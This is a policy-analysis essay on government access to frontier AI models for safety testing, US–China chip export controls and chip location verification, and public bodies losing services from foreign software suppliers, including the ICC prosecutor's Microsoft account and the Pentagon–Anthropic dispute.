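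The US government soon reversed its position. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change in a speech in London the next day. He had lobbied for it and credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and company heads together.

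Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg pressed him on how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". That caution seems right because, by Stan's account, Britain lobbied the United States into changing its policy, and this administration or a later one could reverse the change just as quickly.

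The first test of the new arrangement was Anthropic's next release, Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. Its system card has a section on testing by AISI, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic publishes these cards when it releases a model, so AISI very probably examined Mythos 5.2 beforehand. It is less certain how thorough the examination was. The section is in the part of the card about alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, and not the part about hacking ability. AISI's December results for Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI wrote that it expected to test other labs' models later. Three weeks after the release, it had apparently not yet tried Mythos 5.2 on its hardest network.

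AISI may also have started late. METR (2026) dates its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, the day before Politico's story. If AISI had to wait for the October reversal, it had at most about four weeks before the launch.

### The European Union's slower route

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September. The talks with Anthropic had taken five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which means they began in April. The EU had lost an earlier offer because of the June export order. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time ENISA got Mythos 5, and that the agency still had no access to the newer model.

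That order explains only part of the delay, since ENISA waited another ten weeks after it ended. Either Anthropic and the Commission still had terms to settle, or Anthropic was waiting for informal approval from the US government, with which it was then discussing access for foreign partners. AISI was already testing Mythos 5 in July. Its existing relationship with Anthropic seems to have got it access at least six weeks earlier than ENISA, although the two bodies also had different jobs. AISI examines models before release when it can, whereas ENISA received a model that selected organisations had been using since June and mainly wanted to find vulnerabilities with it. BDM reports that ENISA is now also testing GPT-6 Astra, which gives it a second source.

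On paper, the EU has a much stronger position than Britain. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The office can require a developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

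These powers might not have given ENISA access to the model. The AI Office holds them to check compliance and investigate risks, and they do not entitle a separate agency to use a model to find flaws in European systems.

The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are tied to the European market, and Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The Commission could reply that Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model, so selling Fable in Europe brings that model under the Act. It would then have to establish that it may examine the model with its safeguards relaxed, preferably before release, when the Act gives it the least power over a developer. A developer would probably contest both points.

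A conflict with American law would be even harder to resolve. If Washington forbade foreign access, as it did in June, Anthropic would risk criminal penalties at home by obeying the European Commission, or a fine in Europe by obeying Washington. It would almost certainly risk the fine or leave the European market.

The AI Office does not appear to have used its enforcement powers to get Mythos 5. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) describes Anthropic granting access after negotiations, although the powers had been in force for more than five weeks. It is unclear whether the office has formally demanded any other model. The powers may still have helped the negotiators, since Anthropic knew that refusing could lead to a formal demand.

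### Security, legal powers and skill

Washington has a better case for going first than the remark about American companies suggests. Anyone with access to a model like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off can use it to look for flaws in American systems before their owners have repaired them. Each additional organisation with that access increases the risk that the access, or a list of flaws, could leak. A few weeks' head start would give American agencies time to make repairs. AISI's July incident adds to the worry because it happened in a foreign government's test environment.

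This argument is stronger for making foreign companies wait than for making AISI wait. AISI is part of a close ally's government and has often handled models in this state. Its work doesn't delay American repairs either, since both governments can test at the same time, as their institutes did with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Washington also dropped the request within three weeks of its becoming public, which suggests that officials did not think early British access was very dangerous.

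Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, sees a political motive that would outlast any particular security concern. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He says a British strategy that relies on AISI for more than the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal weakens his argument somewhat, but his prediction covers years and the renewed access is only weeks old. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain would get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. There is no sign that the US government set any such condition.

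American testers rely on voluntary access too. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews, according to Stan. But a developer that refuses CAISI risks another order like the one in June, while one that refuses AISI faces no comparable risk.

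Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concludes that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A legal duty would help against a developer that preferred not to cooperate. It would have helped much less in September, when the obstacle was another government. A British law would most naturally apply to models on the British market, and Mythos 5.1 was not on it. The EU's experience suggests the same, since the Commission had legal powers and ENISA still got Mythos 5 later than AISI did. The comparison is weak, though, because the powers were new and the Commission seems not to have used them.

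AISI's defenders put more trust in its skill. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If that's true, a developer that leaves AISI out loses some of the best free testing available and may learn of a fault like the one AISI found in Mythos 5 only after customers do. The American government has a similar interest, because its own testers could miss something that AISI would catch. OpenAI kept giving AISI models after the July findings, which fits this view. But skill did not get AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and a minister had been lobbying for access before it was restored, so it is hard to say how much the quality of the testing contributed.

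AISI also needs access to stay skilled. Its April tests would no longer distinguish between the best models, and it could discover that only by running newer models on them. If American labs shut it out permanently, it could still work with open-weight models. AISI has found that the best recent ones match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, so it would learn roughly what the leading models could do about half a year late. It would learn very little about how a particular closed model behaves, because a fault like the one in Mythos 5 might not appear in another developer's equally capable model.

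## American chips in China: export controls, location checks and the rare-earth reply

China, like Britain, depends on American technology, and many of its AI companies train and test their systems on Nvidia's chips. But it has more to bargain with than Britain had when American labs withheld their models, because it refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which American factories cannot quickly get elsewhere. The US and Chinese governments have each restricted exports, then eased some limits under pressure from the other. A truce suspends China's broadest rare-earth controls until 10 January 2027, but the US tightened its chip controls again on 19 November 2026. The dispute has also made Chinese officials suspicious of the chip features that could one day help verify an AI agreement.

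### Two chokepoints

American control over the supply of AI chips depends on allies, because Nvidia designs the leading AI processors in California but relies on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands to get them made. In October 2022 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A later BIS notice, reproduced on frtracker.app, cites uses of AI such as electronic warfare and mass surveillance. The equipment controls probably matter more in the long run, because they limit how quickly China can make substitutes for the chips it cannot buy.

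The export controls restrict chips for safety work as well as for other work. A Chinese laboratory needs the same processors to check a model for dangerous abilities as it does to train one. If it runs short of them, it has to choose between the two, and commercial pressure favours training.

Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that two of them, dysprosium and terbium, are critical for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. Chipmaking machines also use rare-earth magnets to position silicon wafers precisely, so a long embargo could eventually affect the supply of chips.

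Cutting off chips or rare earths takes effect slowly. A data centre that can't buy more chips keeps the ones it has, and a magnet factory can run until its stock is gone. By contrast, users of Claude Fable 5 lost access on the evening of the June order. Replacing the lost supply is also slow, because a new refinery or chip plant usually takes years to build.

### From tariffs to a truce

In April 2025, days after Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Rare-earth magnets ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week in May. The US had meanwhile blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier export rules. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the trade deal over magnets.

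In late September 2025 the US extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad that contained Chinese rare earths worth as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The US had long used the same kind of rule to control foreign-made chips. China also said it would review case by case any sale of rare earths for making advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and the two governments suspended these measures for a year.

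On 9 November 2026, one day before the one-year suspension was due to lapse, China extended it by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the two governments formalised the extension of the wider trade truce before an expected meeting between Trump and Xi. China also extended to 27 January 2027 a separate suspension of older restrictions on selling minerals such as gallium and germanium to the US (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). The truce covers China's later and broader controls, but the licensing rules for the first seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, have stayed in force throughout, so exporters still need Beijing's permission to sell the metals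 that caused the shortage in 2025.

### How a chip can show where it is

Export controls are hard to enforce once a chip has left the factory, because smugglers can buy chips through companies in countries where sales are legal and send them on to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale smuggling and assesses location verification, a technical check that a chip is in the country where it is supposed to be. One version of the check uses the time a message takes to travel:

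1. The chip keeps a secret cryptographic key in protected hardware, and the verifier holds the matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The signature ties the reply to one particular chip. The delay then puts a limit on how far away that chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), and they have to go there and back:

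Maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 3 ms, the chip is within 3 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 300 km of the server. A reply from a chip 4,500 km away, roughly the distance from Singapore to Beijing, takes at least 2 × 4,500 km ÷ 200 km/ms = 45 ms.

Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the verifier runs a server in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km away and Beijing is much further, so a chip in either place would need at least 20 ms to reply over fibre. A reply within 5 ms puts the chip no more than 500 km from the server, which rules out both places.

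Delays can only make a chip look further away than it is. They occur because cables take indirect routes, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. The server can reduce their effect by repeating the test many times and keeping the fastest reply. A smuggler gains nothing by forwarding the server's message to a chip hidden in Beijing, because the message still has to travel there and back. The limit of 200 km per ms is not quite absolute, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per ms. A smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could stretch the 300 km in the first example to 450 km, which could matter near a border but not for a chip 2,000 km away.

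A slow or missing reply to a location check proves very little. A chip that takes 50 ms to reply may be in Beijing, or it may be in Johor behind a congested network. A chip that doesn't reply may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or its owner may keep it off the internet for security. The check can therefore confirm an honest owner's account of where a chip is, but it can't prove that a chip was smuggled, so someone still has to inspect in person.

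A fast reply can mislead if someone has extracted the chip's secret key, because any computer near the server could then answer in the chip's place. The verifier must also be sure that nobody has tampered with the server or moved it. Even a genuine reply shows only where the chip is, not who is using it over the internet or whether that person is training a model or testing one.

### The H20 dispute and the Chip Security Act

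In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to detect smuggling. On 31 July, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's security risks and hand over documents.

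Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. It later argued that hackers could find and use any kill switch built into a chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, and Nvidia had a strong commercial reason not to install a backdoor, since the discovery of one would ruin sales far beyond China. But Nvidia can't prove that its chips don't have one. A modern processor has tens of billions of transistors and runs software that Nvidia writes and updates, so an outside examination could miss a hidden function.

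Chinese officials also had reasons for caution unrelated to the H20's design. In 2014, leaked documents showed that the US National Security Agency had intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance tools in it. Two weeks before the summons, Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. A government that wanted to help its own chipmakers would have done the same, so the summons is poor evidence of how seriously Beijing took the security risk.

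Supporters of the Chip Security Act say it rules out kill switches. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". That wording describes detection, and a chip can sign a message about its location without allowing remote shutdown. This distinction is less reassuring to Beijing, because a buyer who can't inspect the chip's software can't tell whether it does more than report location, and Congress could amend the law after the chips are installed.

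Under the committee's version, timed signals are one of about four options, alongside measures such as on-site audits, and the Commerce Department would choose. The department would have up to a year after the act became law to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give a cheat time to move chips before the inspectors arrive. This seems right, and it is a reason to combine the methods, since a suspiciously slow or missing reply to a timed signal could trigger an unannounced visit.

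In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

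In early December 2026 the act was still not law. It is one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers may add to the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) explains that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. Congress still has to agree on a final text. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of bills that would tighten limits on chip sales to China (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His support makes it more likely that at least some of the chip measures will pass.

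### How many H200 chips China has bought

While Congress debated tracking, the Trump administration allowed sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. BIS rates processors by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, BIS stopped presuming it would refuse applications to export the H200 to China and began to judge each one separately.

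The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent US laboratory has to test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows. The testing reassures US officials, but it also means that chips made in Taiwan pass through the US before they reach China, which gives Chinese officials another reason to worry about tampering.

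The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. But Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

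By then Beijing was the main obstacle. It let in the first H200 deliveries in August but required each company to keep most of its American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to increase China's reliance on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips.

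Nobody appears to have published how many H200s China has bought in total. The best clues are in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cost at least $15 billion at those prices, so most of them can't be part of that quarter's sales. The number in use on the mainland is probably in the tens of thousands.

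In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more. She gave no reason. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting for permission to enter, so Nvidia had little reason to send more.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in Malaysia or Thailand over the internet, and that chip would pass every location check. This was legal for years under a BIS exemption for cloud computing that dates from 2009, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the Trump administration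 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. The rule controls the chips in a data centre and does not treat each login as an export. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries under US restrictions.

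Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), a small fraction of the 10,000 that individual Chinese companies have imported. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. It also applies when an operator makes chips available to Chinese customers long after buying them. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Separately, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

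The rule is aimed at cases like that of Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. The US bars the sale of these chips to Chinese firms. He said Moonshot had probably trained models on them and had also distilled Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusation (Stan (2026), in *White House*).

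Faisal (2026) says in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all overseas access (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The forecast came from unnamed sources a week after the rule began, and Moonshot may avoid a complete cut-off by using licensed data centres or staying under the threshold.

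Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already fallen behind with its next flagship model. One source blamed this partly on American labs' better defences against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI also released a smaller model that it says performs like much larger ones, so a chip shortage may also encourage Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently.

Data-centre operators in Asia can replace lost customers more easily than Moonshot can replace lost chips. The Business Times reports that some have begun approaching American clients. The price of renting a top Nvidia chip fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, which might reflect lost Chinese demand, although rental prices move for many reasons. If the fall is typical, operators would lose little by obeying the rule. They also have good reason to obey, because they need Washington's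 permission to buy more chips. But enforcement now depends on operators knowing who ultimately owns each customer, and ownership is easier to conceal than a building's location.

### Restraint or delay

Mutual dependence restrained both governments for a time. China suspended its October 2025 controls within weeks of announcing them, and the US suspended its wider blacklist. Washington also let Nvidia sell China the H20 and then the H200, although Nvidia's lobbying helped with the second decision. In November 2026, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium restrictions even though the remote-access rule had taken effect five days earlier. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) interprets this as an effort to avoid escalation after Trump and Xi's summit the week before.

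This restraint was limited, since fear of retaliation did not stop the US from introducing its rule on rented chips ten days after the rare-earth truce was renewed. China's suspensions now end in January, and officials on both sides have to plan for a possible lapse. The chokepoints seem to deter sudden, sweeping cut-offs better than narrow ones. A complete rare-earth embargo in reply to the chip rule would damage China's own trade and invite a much harsher response, so Washington could reasonably expect to avoid serious retaliation. But a series of narrow measures can add up to nearly the same cut-off that neither side would risk in one step.

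Both governments are also using the pause to become less dependent on each other. Beijing is keeping out chips that its own companies want, which slows those companies now but creates a market for Chinese chipmakers. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. Copeland's theory predicts this behaviour when states expect trade to be cut off. If these efforts succeed, each side will have less to fear from the other's retaliation, and the restraint will weaken.

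Some researchers have proposed offering China chips in return for commitments on AI safety. So far Washington has mostly used chips to bargain over trade, and Beijing's refusal of large H200 shipments suggests that it would now make fewer concessions for them than it would have in 2025.

### Verification with chips that the owner distrusts

Location verification could in principle serve both countries, since under an agreement on AI each might want to check that the other's declared chips were where it said they were. But China first encountered the idea as a way to enforce American export controls, and its regulator treated it as a security threat within three months of the bill's introduction. If Congress makes tracking compulsory, Chinese officials will have more reason to see any similar request as an attempt to police them.

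The two sides could reduce some of this suspicion if each ran its own timing servers and engineers from both could examine the code that signs the replies. But the chip would still come from one side's company, and the buyer would have to trust everything else inside it. A separate device that both governments had built or inspected might be easier to accept, but it would be harder to tie securely to a particular chip.

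The larger problem is that a mechanism inside Nvidia's chips can't locate a processor made by Huawei, and James reports that domestic chips already dominate the Chinese market. Every Chinese buyer who switches to them for fear of an American kill switch reduces the share of China's computing that an American-built check could cover.

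## Public bodies cut off or restricted by their software suppliers

Public bodies also rent ordinary software and cloud storage from foreign companies, which can withdraw them. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Later that year Microsoft switched off services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit after press reports of mass surveillance. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not allow two uses of Claude. An AI regulator or testing body that rents from the same companies could also lose services or have its use restricted, and American investigators may be able to obtain its files. But Microsoft and Anthropic both defended their restrictions as safeguards and had a reasonable case.

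According to European Commission and Parliament figures cited by Nolan, the EU gets more than 80 percent of its technology and 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside the union. The research firm Epoch AI estimates that the US and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing. These shares show how common the dependence is, but not how fast a particular body could switch suppliers.

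### The prosecutor's email account

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes, issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. On 6 February 2025 Donald Trump imposed sanctions that barred American companies from providing services to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to *Life under sanctions*, an article on the website Justice Info, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan could no longer use his Microsoft account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

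Microsoft (2025) denied that it had ever ceased or suspended its services to the ICC, and said it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection" of Khan, the sanctioned official. That statement confirms that Khan lost his account but does not identify who disconnected him. Satariano and Smialek (2025) reported in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had suspended the account, and that the company said it had made this decision in consultation with the court.

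In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, gave British MPs a different account, saying that the decision was the ICC's and not Microsoft's, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record. The company returned to roughly its 2025 wording. The correction makes it hard to believe that the court acted alone.

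Whether Microsoft or the court closed Khan's account probably made little difference to the outcome. Serving him could have exposed Microsoft to criminal penalties in the United States, so if the court did disconnect him, it may have done so to protect the service for everyone else. Microsoft still had some discretion. It told the *New York Times* that it had since changed its policy, and that four ICC judges whom Washington sanctioned in June 2025 had kept their accounts.

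Khan could replace his email quickly, but the court as a whole needed longer to change its software. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the United States was considering sanctions on the entire ICC, and that the court had paid salaries in advance and was looking for other suppliers. At the end of October the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. The court had taken almost nine months to choose a replacement and still had to install it. If the United States had sanctioned the whole court in February, the court would have been without its ordinary office software for much of that time.

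The US has not imposed sanctions of this kind on an AI regulator. It came a little closer in December 2025, when it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had overseen the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the country. Unlike a visa ban, financial sanctions on the head of the EU's AI Office would oblige Microsoft to act. If that person also administered the office's cloud account, the office's testers could lose access to their systems too. Having a second administrator would be a simple precaution, but it would not help if the sanctions covered the whole office.

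In June 2025 a British parliamentarian asked the science department, AISI's parent body, what Khan's case meant for its own use of Microsoft products. According to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025), the department replied that Microsoft had strongly denied blocking the account, so it would be inappropriate to comment further. That was a poor reason not to answer, because American sanctions can cause a British official to lose an account whichever organisation closes it.

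### What the CLOUD Act can reach

American authorities can also obtain a public body's data without interrupting its service. In 2013 Microsoft refused to give American investigators a customer's emails stored in Dublin, arguing that a US warrant did not extend to Ireland. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it.

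Under the act, investigators normally need a warrant to read the contents of a file on a foreign server, and a judge must find probable cause that the file contains evidence of a crime. They serve the warrant on the provider, and a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer. The provider can ask a judge to cancel the demand if complying would break another country's law, but the act's own procedure for this covers only countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

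A European regulator might investigate an American AI developer while keeping the evidence on an American company's cloud. If US prosecutors were investigating the same developer for fraud, they could ask a judge for those files, which might include confidential reports from employees. The regulator might not find out for months. It would have been watched rather than cut off, so it could carry on with its work, but its sources would have reason to stop talking to it.

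Such a request is probably rare, because prosecutors have to show a link to a crime and could usually get the evidence from the developer. Espionage is a more serious worry for a body that holds a list of unrepaired flaws or the questions for a secret test. American intelligence law has also let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers without a warrant for each person.

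The act applies to companies wherever they store their data, so storing it in Europe doesn't solve the problem. Encryption helps more. If a testing body encrypts its files and keeps the key itself, the provider can hand over only scrambled data, and the act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt it. This works well for archives but less well for a running test, because a processor ordinarily has to decrypt the questions and the model's answers to work on them.

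Milward also told the MPs that Microsoft has promised in its contracts to defend government customers in American courts, and that it sells a version of its Azure cloud that can run some workloads for a time without a connection to the company. The disconnected version could keep a testing body working through a short cut-off, but the legal promise would help little against a sudden order. Using only services provided from within Britain also restricts the choice of tools. Milward said that only about 1,800 of the 10,000 or more AI services on Azure were available that way.

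Milward also argued that Washington had little reason to cut off an ally that buys one of its greatest exports. Liam Byrne, who chaired the hearing, replied that the US had been threatening to invade Greenland. Four months later, the June 2026 order cut off every ally's access to two Anthropic models at once, which suggests that commercial interest protects allies less than Milward thought.

### Microsoft and the Israeli unit

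On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* says the unit collected millions of calls in Gaza and the West Bank with its own equipment, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. It acted without a government order, to enforce its own terms of service, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

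Microsoft based its decision on limited evidence. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees that the company had not opened any of the Israeli defence ministry's files. Reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as financial accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the *Guardian*'s story by showing that the ministry used AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Billing records can show that a customer stores a very large archive, but not whether it contains phone calls or satellite pictures. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

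Microsoft therefore relied mostly on outsiders to detect the misuse. It might never have started its review without the press reports, since Israel's defence ministry was unlikely to report itself. Employees had also been protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, and about a dozen were fired or arrested, according to The New Arab.

The restriction seems to have come too late to stop the surveillance. The *Guardian* later reported, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft took seven weeks after the article to investigate and act, apparently longer than the unit needed to move the data. Microsoft ended its own part in the project, but a single supplier can do little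 more while a competitor is willing to take the customer.

Microsoft continued to provide other services to Israel, including cybersecurity. The Abolitionist Law Center's *Microsoft Corporation Provided with Notice of Exposure to Liability* (December 2025) demanded that the company end every service that Israel was using unlawfully. A broader cut-off would have put more pressure on the military, but it could also have disabled systems that protect hospitals or power stations from hackers.

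The episode is a warning for proposals that cloud companies should help police AI. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to report foreign customers who train very large models. A provider can tell from its own meters that a customer is using thousands of processors for weeks, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A customer could also spread a training run over several providers so that each sees only a part.

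A supplier could decide that an AI testing body has broken its terms, because testing can look like abuse. Testers run hacking tools, generate malicious code and ask models about dangerous pathogens. The supplier's automated system might suspend the account before anyone has read the testers' explanation, so a testing body needs written permission in advance and the name of someone who can restore the service.

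The same privacy commitments that made the Israeli unit hard to investigate would protect the testers. If Microsoft routinely read customers' files to look for surveillance, it could also read a regulator's test questions, which could undermine independent testing because Microsoft develops its own AI models. An outside investigator could more safely inspect the files when there is strong evidence of abuse, though a foreign military is unlikely to agree to that.

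### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the third dispute, the supplier and customer were in the same country. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin found for Anthropic on most of its claims.

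In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. He also said that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address.

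Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply chain risk or force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies. Judge Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

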